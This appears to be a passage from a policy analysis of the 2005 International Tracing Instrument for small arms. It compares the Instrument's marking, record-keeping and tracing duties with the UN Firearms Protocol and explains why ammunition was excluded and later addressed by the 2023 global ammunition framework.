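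Much of the import marking could be done more cheaply by manufacturers, who can add the import mark before shipping a weapon if they know its destination. The West African small arms convention of June 2006 calls for this, and for marking at import when the destination is unknown. The Instrument does not prevent states from arranging this among themselves, but it does not call for it.

The qualifier weakens the duty because each government decides for itself what is possible. But mandatory wording does not guarantee marks either. By 2009, Persi Paoli could identify only 24 states among the Protocol's 101 parties and signatories that required import marks or other marks added after manufacture, although many of the rest had supplied no information. Large producers can also come to accept a mandatory rule. *The NPC Standing Committee Ratified the UN Firearms Protocol* (2023), from China's Ministry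 of Foreign Affairs, reports the legislature's decision to join the Protocol.

### Weapons that governments already held

States accepted a weaker marking duty for the millions of weapons already in armories. Under paragraph 8(d), they will take "all necessary measures" to ensure that the weapons their armed and security forces held for their own use in December 2005 are "duly marked". The text does not define "duly marked", and it says that these marks need not meet the standard for new weapons. An army could perhaps comply by using its own inventory numbers, even if foreign police could not interpret them.

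The Small Arms Survey calls this standard relatively low and points to a potential loophole in the words "for their own use". A government might argue that this wording excludes surplus rifles it is holding for sale or as a gift to an ally. This is a serious gap in a text about tracing, because weapons are diverted from government stocks.

A stronger rule would have applied the marking standard for new weapons to old ones. This would have been expensive, because soldiers or contractors would have had to take existing weapons out of storage and mark them one by one. Some governments may also have disliked having captured rifles visibly marked with their country of origin, but cost is the likelier reason for the low standard.

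Paragraph 8(d) sets a low standard, but it goes beyond the Firearms Protocol, which has no rule for marking the weapons that armies and police forces already hold. Some delegations wanted to copy the Protocol's exclusion of many government transfers, and this was among the most serious disputes over the general provisions. The working group instead agreed on paragraph 3, which says that the Instrument does not restrict the right of states to acquire, make, transfer and keep weapons for their defense. As the Survey observes, this is obvious, since marking a rifle does not stop an army from owning it. Supporters of a broad text therefore kept government transfers in scope while conceding almost nothing.

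The Instrument has a weaker marking duty than the Protocol for weapons that governments permanently transfer to civilians. The Protocol requires a mark identifying the transferring country at the time of every such transfer. The Instrument requires one only if the weapon's existing marks do not allow tracing.

Under paragraph 9, states will uniquely mark and record any illicit weapons the authorities find, or destroy them, as soon as possible, and will store them securely in the meantime. The Protocol makes destruction the normal outcome for seized firearms and requires marks on any that are not destroyed. It does not require the mark to be unique, and it has no rule on storage while the authorities decide.

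### How long to keep records

Delegates had alternatives to the Firearms Protocol's ten-year period for keeping records. The expert group had suggested keeping them "as long as needed for the purposes of tracing", which lets each state decide how long that is, though it sounds stricter. Many delegations wanted governments to keep records indefinitely, or at least for much longer than ten years.

Under the final text, states will keep records indefinitely "to the extent possible", and in any case will keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all others, including import and export records, for at least 20. The minimum periods have no qualifier, which makes them among the firmest commitments in the Instrument.

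Twenty years is still short compared with the life of a rifle. A government that did only the minimum could have discarded an export record from December 2005 in December 2025, while the factory's record of the same weapon would have to be kept until 2035. The police could then learn who made the rifle but perhaps not where it went. The duty also began only when the Instrument was adopted, so it could not restore records that governments or companies had already thrown away.

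The Instrument is vaguer than the treaty about what the records should contain. The Protocol lists what to record for international sales: the marks, the licence dates, the countries of export, import and transit, the final recipient, and the description and quantity of the goods. Under the Instrument, a state should keep "accurate and comprehensive records" of all marked weapons in its territory that let its officials trace an illicit weapon promptly and reliably. Each state chooses its own method, so it can presumably keep a central database or leave the files with manufacturers and dealers.

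Paragraph 13 addresses one weakness of leaving records with dealers. When a company goes out of business, its weapons records will have to be forwarded to the state, "in accordance with its national legislation". The Protocol's article on record-keeping has no such rule.

### Answering another state's questions

A trace under the Instrument begins when a state asks another about a weapon it has found on its own territory and considers illicit. Governments do not share their weapons records in advance. The other state will acknowledge the request "within a reasonable time" and provide all available information relevant to tracing. The Instrument sets no deadline in days or weeks. Many delegations had asked to limit the information to what is relevant because they feared that governments would use tracing requests for political ends.

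The Firearms Protocol has only one paragraph on tracing, which requires parties to respond promptly to requests "within available means". The Small Arms Survey considers the Instrument's detailed tracing procedure its greatest addition to earlier agreements. Usefully, the requesting state decides whether a weapon is illicit. It has to explain why it thinks so, and the other state can ask for more information but cannot refuse to answer just because it disagrees.

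A state can also delay, restrict or withhold its answer to a tracing request under paragraph 22 if disclosure would compromise an ongoing criminal investigation or violate a law protecting confidential information. It can do the same if the requesting state cannot guarantee confidentiality, or "for reasons of national security consistent with the Charter of the United Nations".

Opponents of broad exceptions won one concession. An earlier draft would have let a state refuse to answer a tracing request if answering would breach its domestic law, and delegates narrowed this exception to confidentiality laws. Under the broader wording, a government could have escaped the duty by passing almost any law against disclosure.

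The national security exception had broad support and echoed the negotiators' mandate. The Control Arms campaign criticized it with some reason, since a government whose own arsenal supplied a rebel group has an obvious motive to cite national security. The reference to the UN Charter limits the exception slightly, but the Instrument gives no court or committee the power to decide whether a refusal is justified.

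The main safeguard is paragraph 23, under which a state that refuses, delays or restricts its answer on these grounds will tell the requesting state why. Suppose a government asks a neighbor about fifty rifles with consecutive serial numbers and receives a reply citing national security. It may ask for clarification, though the text does not require the neighbor to provide any. But even a bare refusal is informative, and after several the government may conclude that its neighbor is not acting in good faith. The Survey similarly says that paragraph 22 gives evasive states "broad cover", while paragraph 23 makes evasion more apparent, at least to the state that asked.

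### Peacekeepers, central data and the missing annexes

Delegates disagreed from the first session about whether anyone other than a state should be able to request a trace. The most important candidates were UN peacekeeping missions, which often work where the local government has collapsed and nobody else can send a request. By the final evening, the negotiators had removed the missions from the tracing provisions. The final text mentions peacekeeping only in paragraph 3, which covers the right of states to have weapons for it.

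A mission that recovers rifles can still write to the country that made them, but that country has not promised to answer. The working group's report recommended that the UN consider the matter further. Interpol offered a partial solution, because it can work directly with a mission's civilian police. In Kosovo, for example, the UN police already had access to Interpol's communications network and databases under a 2002 agreement.

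A central institution had even less support. At the first session, states unanimously stressed that existing organizations should take priority, and almost nobody wanted a new body, even a modest clearing-house for information. States gave the UN Secretariat the job of circulating each country's contact details and the marks each country uses to show manufacture or import. Interpol may pass on requests, help with investigations and train officials if the state concerned asks.

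Neither organization receives a list of weapons under the Instrument. Berkol's common register would in principle have let an investigator look up a rifle's recorded transfers in one place. Under the Instrument, police must ask each country in turn, and one missing file or refusal can end the trace. This arrangement lets governments keep control of information about their armies and gun owners. That probably mattered a great deal to them, since many states insisted on confidentiality throughout the talks.

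The technical annexes, by contrast, failed because delegates ran out of time. All three of Thalmann's drafts had places for annexes, which would have contained voluntary advice on marking and records, a job description for national contact offices, and standard forms for requests and replies. Several states sent in proposed texts. Others said that the group would have to agree on the contents before attaching them, even though they would not be binding. According to UNIDIR, delegates had agreed on only about 40 percent of the Instrument's operative provisions with three days left. They dropped the annexes, including the standard forms, which might have reduced the number of vague requests.

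### The pattern in the bargains

| Outcome | Duty | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | Mark each new weapon | Maker, country and serial number, or a unique mark combining symbols and a code |
| Accepted in full | Make marks usable | Visible without tools, readable and durable |
| Accepted in full | Keep records for a minimum period | 30 years for manufacture, 20 for everything else |
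| Accepted in full | Deal with illicit weapons found | Mark and record them, or destroy them |
| Accepted in full | Give reasons for refusing a trace | Explain to the requesting state |
| Accepted with qualifiers | Mark imported weapons | "To the extent possible" |
| Accepted with qualifiers | Mark existing government stocks | "Duly marked", below the standard for new weapons |
| Accepted with qualifiers | Keep records indefinitely | "To the extent possible" |
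| Accepted with qualifiers | Answer tracing requests | Subject to the exceptions in paragraph 22 |
| Rejected | Answer requests from peacekeeping missions | Left to each state's choice |
| Rejected | Create a central institution | Limited roles for the UN and Interpol |
| Rejected | Attach technical annexes | None |

States more readily agreed to mark new weapons and keep their own records than to do expensive work or let outsiders see their data. Cost probably explains most of the weakness in the duties on imports and old stocks. The wish to control information better explains the grounds for refusing requests and the lack of central data, and perhaps the exclusion of peacekeepers.

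The Firearms Protocol already required states to mark new weapons and imported ones. States accepted the first duty, perhaps because it changed little, but weakened the second. An existing treaty rule was therefore not enough to secure agreement when many governments expected the work to be expensive.

Some results do not fit the pattern well. The annexes were voluntary, would have placed little burden on states and threatened no one's secrets, but they still failed. The duty to mark and record seized weapons is firm, even though a country emerging from a civil war may have tens of thousands of them. It can reduce the work by destroying them. States also gave up the right to dispute another government's view that a weapon is illicit, which was a significant concession.

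Some of the weak wording may also have been accidental rather than a considered defense of national interests. Batchelor and McDonald report that many delegations did not properly understand the technical issues, and that some pushed to weaken the instrument even though they appeared to want an effective one. They compare this to "friendly fire" but judge that it did minimal harm in these talks.

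### Did the softer form make stricter duties possible?

The politically binding Instrument is stricter than the Firearms Protocol, a treaty, on how long records are kept, how visible marks are, existing government stocks and the procedure for tracing. It also covers more kinds of weapon. The Protocol is stricter on import marks and on government weapons sold to civilians, and more specific about what records contain. It also requires its parties to criminalize falsifying or illegally removing a weapon's marks. The Instrument only asks states to encourage manufacturers to make marks harder to remove, which the Protocol also does.

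If governments promise more when a text is not legally binding, the stricter duties could be a benefit of the political form. Batchelor and McDonald provide some evidence that governments do this. During the last session, Thalmann learned that several delegations were taking cautious positions and pushing to weaken his third draft significantly because they assumed the result would be a treaty. The two advisers suggest that the content might have been stronger if states had settled the legal form earlier.

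But the same evidence makes it harder to argue that the strict duties survived because the instrument was only politically binding. Several delegations had been negotiating as if every sentence would become law, and they still joined a consensus on keeping manufacturing records for 30 years. The political form may have made the final approval easier, but it probably had little influence on the wording.

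The regional treaties are a further reason for doubt. The West African convention and the Nairobi Protocol are both legally binding. Persi Paoli's comparison shows that the West African convention requires marks identifying the importer and the country and year of import. The Nairobi Protocol requires marks that identify state-owned weapons. Fifteen states belonged to the West African group and twelve to the Nairobi Protocol, and each group was made up of neighbors with a common trafficking problem. In the tracing talks, any government could block agreement, including some that expected to pay for import marks and gain little from them. The need for consensus probably weakened the import rule more than any uncertainty about whether it would be legally binding.

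## Why was ammunition left out?

The negotiators weakened the rule on import marks, but they dropped ammunition entirely. All three of Thalmann's drafts had contained provisions on it. Christophe Carle, then deputy director of UNIDIR, pointed out soon afterwards that the word occurs only twice in the finished Instrument. Both times it is part of the full title of the Firearms Protocol.

According to the Small Arms Survey, the United States opposed covering ammunition and the EU wanted to cover it. Most other delegations sided with one or the other, and only a few said they were flexible.

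### What the mandate covered

Opponents argued that the talks could not cover ammunition because the mandate mentioned only "illicit small arms and light weapons", and several refused to discuss ammunition at all. Supporters replied that a UN expert panel had included ammunition when it defined that phrase in 1997.

The panel's definition listed small arms, light weapons, and ammunition and explosives separately. The third list included rifle cartridges, hand grenades and landmines. *Ammunition and the ATT*, a briefing by the peacebuilding charity Saferworld for the later talks on an arms trade treaty, notes that the panel also described ammunition as "an integral part" of the weapons used in conflicts.

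The opponents' reading was reasonable too. When governments wanted an agreement to cover ammunition, they had usually said so. The Inter-American convention and the Firearms Protocol, for example, both have the word in their titles. The 1997 panel had also recommended a separate UN study of ammunition and explosives, which suggests it saw them partly as a subject of their own. The Programme of Action has no substantive provision on ammunition.

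The expert group of 2002–2003 did not settle whether to include ammunition before the talks began. It adopted the 1997 definition, listed the ammunition and explosives in it, and described them as "generally regarded as a part of the problem". But it did not mention them in its recommendations or in the parts of its report on marking, record-keeping and tracing. Batchelor and McDonald, writing for UNIDIR, conclude that the group excluded ammunition in practice without formally ruling it out. Both supporters and opponents of including ammunition could therefore cite the group's report.

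Some of the missing work had already been done. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Experts on the Problem of Ammunition* (1999) recommended that every small arms cartridge show its factory, year and production lot in a standard format. It also recommended central registries of the codes and national databases of ammunition production, stocks and transfers. The later expert group only "took note" of this study. Carle, who was one of the eight experts in the 1999 group, partly attributes this to the decision to study ammunition together with explosives, which he thinks obscured the obvious connection between guns and cartridges.

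### Serial numbers and lot codes

A serial number suits a rifle because a rifle lasts for decades. A cartridge is cheap, looks like the others around it and can be fired only once. Manufacturers usually mark it with a headstamp, a few characters pressed into the base of the metal case. There is little room for a long code because the characters have to fit in a narrow ring around the primer, the small cap that ignites the powder. When someone fires the cartridge, the case stays behind with its headstamp.

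Ammunition is also made in much larger quantities than weapons. According to the 1999 study, a typical ammunition plant with eight production lines can make 1.5 million rounds of small arms ammunition a day. Factories assemble cartridges in lots, each made from the same components under nearly identical conditions. A typical lot has between 250,000 and 1 million rounds, so a plant at full capacity would finish up to six lots a day. Few plants run that fast in peacetime. Three countries told the experts that their maximum capacity was between 2.6 and 12.4 times their average output.

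All the ammunition in a lot shares one lot code. Factories use the code mainly for quality control, to trace a defect to the shift and components responsible. Investigators can use the same records to find out where ammunition came from. Without a lot code, they may know only the factory and the year, and a plant working at full capacity for 250 days a year would make 375 million cartridges. A lot code would narrow the candidates to a million at most.

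Many cartridges carry less information than the experts recommended. The 1999 study found no universal standard for marking. The most widespread conventions were those of NATO and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but manufacturers used different alphabets, calendars and symbols. Some dealers ordered cartridges with their own trademark instead of the factory's, and some military units asked for unmarked or secretly coded ones so that nobody could trace them after covert operations.

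At the time of the tracing talks, the Small Arms Survey (2005) described the traditional headstamp as the producer's acronym and the year of manufacture. Lot codes on cartridges are still unusual. Between 2011 and 2024, Conflict Armament Research, an organization that documents weapons in war zones, recorded more than 2,000 different headstamps on small-calibre ammunition. The Small Arms Survey (2025) reports that under 8 percent had four or more marks, and that very few of those marks were lot numbers. Boxes and crates usually do show the lot, so an unopened crate can be more useful to investigators than loose cartridges.

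Suppose a factory makes a single lot of 500,000 cartridges and stamps the same lot code on each one. It sells 300,000 to one country's army, 150,000 to another country's police and 50,000 to a private dealer. After an attack, investigators collect 400 cartridge cases with this code. The factory can tell them when it made the cartridges and who the three buyers were, which rules out its other customers. But the investigators cannot tell from the code which buyer the cartridges went to, or whether someone later stole, sold or gave them away.

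If the investigators also find cases from a second lot that went entirely to the army, the army becomes the most likely source of both, although the attackers may have had two suppliers. If the factory had sold the whole first lot to one customer, the code would have identified that customer. Smaller lots, or a rule against splitting a lot between buyers, would make the codes more informative but production and sales less flexible.

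Carle thought that lot codes would be an "amply sufficient first step" for tracing ammunition in wars, where traffickers ship cartridges by the hundred thousand or the million. He said nobody could realistically chisel the marks off that many live rounds, or search a battlefield afterwards for the empty cases. Lot codes are less useful to a detective with a single cartridge case from a street shooting, which was a drawback because the Instrument was meant to help with ordinary crime as well as wars.

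### Gatumba and the German argument

On 13 August 2004, between the first and second sessions, attackers killed about 150 people at a refugee camp in Gatumba, Burundi. The Control Arms campaign used the massacre as its main example in Amnesty International's *UN 'deal' on arms controls means business as usual* (2005). Spent cartridges at the scene showed that the ammunition came from factories in China, Bulgaria and Serbia. But the campaign said nobody could prove how the ammunition had reached Burundi, because no system existed for tracing it. With one, the campaign said, the people who sold it to the killers could have been held accountable.

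This example shows why ammunition matters, because attackers usually take their guns and leave the cartridge cases on the ground. An instrument that covers only weapons is of no use to investigators who have not recovered one. But the campaign probably claimed too much. A trace would have depended on records that the three countries and their customers might not have kept. If the cartridges showed only a factory and a year, the list of buyers could have been long, and the last lawful buyer could have blamed a theft. Any of the governments could also have cited national security to withhold information, under the exceptions that states accepted for rifles. At best, investigators would have had three governments that had promised to answer, and perhaps a short list of buyers.

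Germany introduced the idea of including ammunition in March 2004, according to the French official in the leaked U.S. Embassy Paris cable. Germany and other supporters reportedly had a broader reason for including it. They believed that many war-torn countries already had so many illicit weapons that the only way left to control the violence was to monitor and restrict the movement of ammunition.

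The account is second-hand and comes from someone who distrusted Germany's motives, but the argument is sensible. Collecting millions of rifles would take decades, and meanwhile the rifles would still work if their owners could get cartridges. The United Nations experts noted in 1999 that inexperienced fighters shoot inaccurately and use a lot of ammunition, so resupply becomes the priority once they have weapons.

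Figures that governments reported in July 2005 are at least consistent with this. Pakistan had confiscated about 20 rounds per weapon over two years, and the Solomon Islands had collected about 85 per weapon. An assault rifle's magazine commonly holds 30, so even the higher figure is less than three full magazines. Seizures don't reliably show how much ammunition armed groups own, because people hide it or fire it before they give up their guns. But if these figures are close to typical, many of those groups would soon need more ammunition.

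It is less clear how much tracing would have helped cut off those supplies. A trace shows where an earlier shipment left legal possession, but someone still has to act on that information. The Small Arms Survey suggested in 2005 that ammunition might be easier to control than weapons because fewer companies make it. The 1999 experts were less hopeful, finding that the technology was widespread and easy to transfer, and that stockpiles left over from the cold war were still supplying new conflicts.

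### The American objections and the French alternative

In 2012, seven years after the tracing talks, governments were negotiating a treaty on the arms trade, and the United States wanted to keep ammunition out of that too. Countryman, the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, gave a full explanation in *Statement at the UN Conference on the Arms Trade Treaty*. He said that his government had taken the same position in discussions of the Tracing Instrument, so his reasons are a fair guide to American thinking in 2005, though he may have refined them since.

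Countryman called ammunition "fungible, consumable, reloadable" and said there was no practical way to mark it for tracing. Governments would have to license and record billions of rounds a year, and since every state imports ammunition, every state would bear the cost. He added that American law enforcement had gained little from controlling domestic ammunition sales in the same way as gun sales, so the United States had dropped most of those controls. It had also spent at least a year asking other governments for workable proposals and received "no substantive responses".

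The point about reloading is correct but minor. Sport shooters can put new powder and a new bullet into a used case, and the headstamp then identifies only the company that made the case. The United Nations experts knew this but did not consider the quantities of reloaded ammunition significant.

The cost argument is convincing against serial numbers on cartridges, but much less so against lot codes. A billion rounds make up between 1,000 and 4,000 lots of typical size, and factories already keep records of their lots for quality control. Wholesalers and armies would have more work than factories, because they split lots and would have to record where each crate went. That would be a burden, especially for poor countries with badly run depots, but a far smaller one than recording every round.

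Saferworld reports that opponents made similar arguments in the tracing talks. They said that the volume of trade would make any rules very costly, and that manufacturers could not put a unique code on every round, so no one could identify the person who had misused a particular round. All of this may be true, but a rifle's serial number does not identify the person who fired it either. Under the Instrument, a trace only has to reach the point where the weapon became illicit, and a lot code can help with that.

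American domestic policy was probably at least as important as these technical objections. The US government had given up most controls on ammunition sales at home, so it would have found it awkward to promise new records abroad. The firearms industry also objected. At a meeting in July 2005, the chairman of a manufacturers' group in the main federation of sport shooting organizations described marking and tracing ammunition as "ill-timed and ill-conceived". The United States did care about illicit ammunition and was willing to pay to destroy surplus rounds, but it did not want rules on tracing them. It told the same meeting that programs it supported in 23 countries had destroyed about 80 million rounds since early 2001.

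France took a middle position. The official interviewed in Paris said his government agreed in principle with including ammunition, but would promote only measures already in use, such as NATO's labelling standards. NATO members would have had to change almost nothing, but the measures would have achieved little if other countries had kept their own systems. Of the three countries whose cartridges turned up at Gatumba, China and Serbia were outside NATO, and Bulgaria had joined less than five months before the massacre. Applying the standards worldwide would have been more useful, but it would have required dozens of other producers to adopt a Western military standard.

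### What the two sides agreed

The preamble of Thalmann's package proposal still stressed "the close association between illicit small arms and light weapons and their ammunition". On the final evening, delegates replaced this with a reference to the need to address "all aspects relating to illicit small arms and light weapons" in a coordinated and comprehensive manner. They also settled on a definition that copies the 1997 panel's lists of small arms and light weapons word for word but omits its list of ammunition and explosives.

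In return, supporters got a recommendation in the working group's report to the General Assembly that the UN address ammunition "in a comprehensive manner as part of a separate process". The recommendation included no deadline or intended outcome for that process, but states eventually agreed on a political framework for managing ammunition in 2023.

The Small Arms Survey considered the recommendation the more tangible half of the deal. The new line in the preamble has little force, but supporters of ammunition controls could cite "all aspects" when they negotiated future mandates. Opponents had kept the word "ammunition" out of the text.

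Carle objected most to the word "separate". He thought a comprehensive approach would have dealt with guns and cartridges together from the start, particularly in marking and tracing. The Survey worried that governments might now also separate them in rules on arms brokers or exports. Cartridges do need different marks from rifles, but there is no such technical reason to treat them differently in those rules.

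The arms trade talks suggest that the worry was justified. In 2011 Egypt argued that the new treaty should exclude ammunition because it was "practically impossible" to mark it or trace its origin, and Countryman made much the same point a year later. Saferworld replied to Egypt that tracing was irrelevant because the treaty was about deciding which exports to allow. Both governments might have opposed including ammunition anyway, but an argument about tracing had become part of a debate about exports.

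### Which causes mattered most

The mandate did not mention ammunition, which gave governments that opposed its inclusion a respectable reason to refuse to discuss it. This made it hard to work out any compromise on marks or records. The working group could still have covered ammunition if all its members had wanted to. If the General Assembly had named ammunition in the mandate, opponents would have had to argue about costs and benefits instead, and might have had to accept a weak rule on lot codes.

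Technical difficulty does not explain why the Instrument has no provision on ammunition at all, even though it made a serial number on every cartridge an unreasonable demand. When governments worried about the cost of import marks, they kept the duty but added "to the extent possible". They could have qualified a duty to mark lot codes in the same way, or only encouraged manufacturers to add them, as the Instrument does for the year and calibre of a weapon. Cost explains the change to the preamble even less, because a sentence about the "close association" between guns and ammunition would not have required anyone to mark or record anything. Opponents probably feared that the sentence would help supporters of ammunition rules in later negotiations.

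The lack of expert preparation was only part of the reason. The 1999 study had already identified the three things a cartridge should show, but nobody had turned this into rules on how long to keep lot records, what a tracing request should contain or how to treat ammunition already in storage. The working group was short of time and technical knowledge, so it would have struggled to write these rules itself. Better preparation would have weakened the claim that tracing ammunition was impractical, but it would probably not have changed the American position. The United States was still opposed in 2012, thirteen years after the 1999 recommendations.

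The remaining explanation is US opposition, which was enough to keep ammunition out because the negotiations required consensus. Egypt's later statements support the Control Arms campaign's claim that Egypt was also among the opponents, but it is hard to know whether the other opponents would have held out without American support. The EU supported including ammunition, but France was lukewarm. Supporters were also trying to get a treaty and mandatory import marks that same evening, so they had several demands to trade away. Ammunition was the one for which opponents could offer a separate process instead of just refusing.

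## Did states later return to the treaty question and to ammunition?

After the 2005 talks, states that had wanted a stronger Instrument could still pursue their aims in two ways. Paragraph 38 let them raise the Instrument's "future development" at later conferences, and the working group had recommended a separate UN process on ammunition. They have since made almost no progress toward a treaty. They got a global agreement on ammunition in 2023, but it is also political, and its tracing provisions are much weaker than the Instrument's.

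### The treaty question since 2008

In July 2008 governments met in New York to review the Programme of Action and the Instrument. *Conference Highlights* (Acheson and Spies, 2008) reports that the old disagreement soon returned. The Caribbean Community argued that the Instrument should have been legally binding and should have covered ammunition. RECSA, the regional body that oversees the Nairobi Protocol, wanted the meeting to recommend a process for making the Instrument binding.

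Colombia asked for the meeting's outcome document to mention this view, and the United States then asked it to include the opposite view. Delegates put both positions into a new paragraph 8. It recorded that some states thought the Instrument ought to be legally binding and that others thought the negotiations had already settled the matter.

Colombia got its position on the record, but it did not secure a study, a working group or a date for returning to the subject. The American reply also showed that paragraph 38 had conceded little, because a government that considered the legal form settled had no reason to discuss it again.

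At later meetings, states argued mainly about other subjects, and neither the 2018 review conference nor the next one, in 2024, opened treaty negotiations. In 2018, states had to vote separately on three paragraphs, two on ammunition and one on the UN's development goals. The 2024 conference adopted its outcome "mostly by consensus", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Small arms review conference ends with consensus-ish adoption of outcome document* (2024). The outcome's main innovation was a group of technical experts on new kinds of weapon. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, calls this a "landmark agreement".

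The legal form came up at the biennial meeting of June 2026, but this time a government wanted to stress how weak the commitments were. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Iran had proposed that the outcome document reaffirm the "voluntary nature" of the measures, which Iran considered consistent with the nature of the Programme and the Instrument. It complained that the final draft did not adequately reflect this and other proposals.

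But delegates had made a late change that moved the text partway toward Iran's position. The draft had listed constitutional and legal systems among the national differences that states would bear in mind. The revision had states resolve to take the measures "subject to" those systems. This gave governments an excuse to leave their laws unchanged, where the draft might still have required them to change those laws. The revision also protected states' commitments under international law, so a party to the Firearms Protocol could not reasonably use it to avoid its obligations under that treaty.

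Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026) describes the week as mostly constructive until the last afternoon. Then the United States asked for separate votes on three paragraphs about capacity building, women's participation and technology transfer, and Iran asked for votes on two that mentioned maritime issues. Belgium, South Africa, Ghana, Colombia and Nigeria wanted to keep the document whole. The meeting rejected the separate votes by 94 to 3, with 24 abstentions, and adopted the document by 128 to 1, with one abstention. The United States then disassociated itself from at least twelve paragraphs.

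The American delegate twice used the treaty term "obligations" for states' commitments under the Programme and the Instrument, when arguing that governments should carry them out without relying on donors forever. Using the word in a speech does not change the legal status of a text that states agreed would be political. It does suggest that even the treaty's main opponent expects other governments to keep their promises. But the same delegate denied that either text contained any commitment to technology transfer, which might have required something of the United States.

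By December 2026, UN members had not turned any provision of the Instrument into a treaty obligation. After 21 years, the Instrument is a poor example of Abbott and Snidal's suggestion that soft law can lead to hard law. Legal duties have instead spread through the Firearms Protocol, which has gained many more parties since 2005. But the main provisions the Instrument adds to those in the Protocol, such as longer record-keeping periods, are law only where a government has enacted them or accepted something similar in a regional treaty.

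The tracing working group and the 2026 meeting both used the rules of the 2001 small arms conference, under which delegates try for consensus but can vote if it fails. The veto in 2005 therefore seems to have come more from governments choosing not to vote than from the rules. Since then, most governments have become readier to outvote objectors over the wording of outcome documents, as they did in 2018 and 2026. They have not tried this with a treaty, probably because a vote cannot make the United States or any other producer join one.

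### A slow way to update the text

Opponents of a treaty argued in 2005 that a political text would be easier to revise. Efforts to update the text for new weapon designs are a fairer test of this claim than efforts to change its legal form, because hardly any government has a principled reason to oppose better technical rules.

A modular rifle has parts that its owner can swap to fire a different calibre. If several parts carry serial numbers, one rifle may end up with numbers that do not match, and the police may send the wrong one to the country of manufacture. The Instrument does not define modular weapons, or weapons with polymer frames or 3D-printed parts. In the expert group, some states suggested that manufacturers should name one main component and that only its number should generate a record. Delegates disagreed about whether to mark the other components, and about how deep a mark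 must be for investigators to recover it after someone has filed it off.

The group created by the 2024 conference first met in June 2026 and will next meet in 2028. It must agree on its recommendations by consensus, no later than the 2030 review conference. If states accept them then, the update will come six years after the decision to create the group and 25 years after the Instrument was adopted. Amending a treaty might have taken even longer, but the need for consensus has also made the Instrument slow to revise.

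### How ammunition got its own process

The General Assembly began work on ammunition in December 2005, the same month it adopted the Instrument, with a resolution on surplus stockpiles. The resolution treated ammunition mainly as a storage problem. Old shells and propellant can explode, and badly guarded depots supply criminals and armed groups. In 2008, a first expert group recommended technical guidelines, which the UN published in 2011 as the International Ammunition Technical Guidelines.

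Acheson and Spies record that Algeria asked in 2008 for a working group or expert group on a tracing instrument for ammunition, and that Norway wanted states to mark ammunition as well as weapons. No such instrument followed. *Marking and Tracing* (2021), a briefing from the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), says that neither the Programme of Action nor the Instrument explicitly included controls on ammunition.

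Bjertén (2025), in *The First Meeting of a New Global Framework on Ammunition*, writes that for years a small number of states blocked any recognition of ammunition under the Programme. In 2018 the majority outvoted them. According to IANSA's *Summary of the outcome of the Third Review Conference* (2021), states kept the two paragraphs that mention ammunition by an "overwhelming vote", then adopted the whole document unanimously. The references did not extend the Programme or the Instrument to ammunition. Bjertén thinks frustration with the blocking minority encouraged governments to pursue the subject elsewhere.

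They had already made some progress through the Arms Trade Treaty, which is legally binding on its parties. The General Assembly adopted it by vote in April 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Control Arms (2025) explains that the treaty's bans on certain transfers and its export risk assessments, in articles 6 and 7, apply to ammunition. Its parties must also run a national system to control ammunition exports. But article 11, on preventing diversion, does not cover ammunition. A government must therefore consider what a buyer might do with a shipment of cartridges before approving the export, but the treaty does not require it to mark the cartridges or help trace them afterwards.

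The treaty is the best evidence that an omitted item can later be covered by law. A year earlier, the United States had argued for leaving ammunition out, partly because governments could not trace it, and it succeeded only in part. The compromise kept the duties that officials can carry out on paper before a sale and dropped those that would require tracking the cartridges afterward.

The separate UN process sped up in December 2017, when the Assembly asked for another expert group on surplus ammunition. Germany led informal consultations in 2018 and 2019, and the experts reported in 2021. They noted that most existing agreements on ammunition covered only small arms cartridges, and they recommended a United Nations framework for every type. The problem in 2005 had been almost the reverse, because the tracing instrument left those cartridges out. The wider scope also gave governments with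 little interest in tracing cartridges a reason to take part, because a badly kept depot of artillery shells is dangerous to the government that owns it.

The Assembly then set up a working group, and this time it settled the legal form in the mandate. The group was to draft "a set of political commitments", without prejudice to national laws on owning and using ammunition. Supporters of binding rules had therefore lost before the first session, but governments did not have to argue about a treaty during the negotiations. The clause on national laws also gave some protection from the outset to governments worried about gun owners at home.

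Albrecht von Wittke of Germany chaired the group, which needed an extra week and met 38 times in all. It adopted its report without a vote on 9 June 2023, after Russia and Belarus disassociated themselves from the result. Maletta and Mustafić report in *The Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management* that Russia objected to the references to gender and to the lack of a "categorical prohibition" on supplying recipients whom the importing government had not authorized. On the second point, Russia wanted a stricter text, so not every critic thought the framework went too far.

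The General Assembly adopted the framework on 4 December 2023. No state voted against it, and Belarus, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. States still disagreed about connecting it to earlier agreements. The Assembly's disarmament committee voted separately on a part of the preamble that referred to the Arms Trade Treaty and the Programme of Action, and kept that part.

### What the framework covers

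The framework has 15 objectives and 85 measures, and covers ammunition from pistol cartridges to the largest shells, from manufacture to use or disposal. Much of it deals with inspecting old ammunition, keeping depots away from houses and preparing inventories. The full text, in the United Nations' *Open-ended working group to elaborate a set of political commitments* (2023), describes the framework as "voluntary", while Maletta and Mustafić call it politically binding. Both descriptions have some basis. States "commit" themselves to the objectives and to appropriate steps toward a common list of measures, and can choose from a second list. Iran wanted both the preamble and the operative provisions to state that the framework is voluntary, but the EU considered this unnecessary.

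Objective 11 covers the marking and tracing of ammunition "under national ownership and control", which in practice means the stocks of armies, police forces and other state bodies. States are to consider minimum standards for marks, such as the manufacturer and year, and for shared identifiers, such as lot numbers. If a manufacturer does not regularly provide basic marks, a government buying ammunition for its own forces should request marks showing the maker, the calibre or type, and the lot. Most of these measures apply only "where feasible", economically viable and consistent with national law.

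| | Tracing Instrument, 2005 | Ammunition framework, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What to mark | Every new weapon, military or civilian | State-owned ammunition |
| Type of mark | Unique to each weapon | Maker and year, plus a shared lot or batch number |
| Records | At least 30 years for manufacture, 20 for the rest | "Relevant records" of international transfers, with no minimum period |
| Requests from other states | Acknowledge and answer, with exceptions | Share information where states jointly agree |
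| Refusals | Explain them to the requesting state | No provision |

The most useful new idea is the sublot, a smaller group within a production lot that has its own number. In the earlier example, a factory split one lot between an army, a foreign police force and a private dealer. If the army and the police had each ordered a separate sublot number, a crate with one of these numbers could be traced to its buyer, which the lot code alone would not allow. The framework also suggests that governments ask manufacturers not to split lots between customers, which would achieve the same result without a second number.

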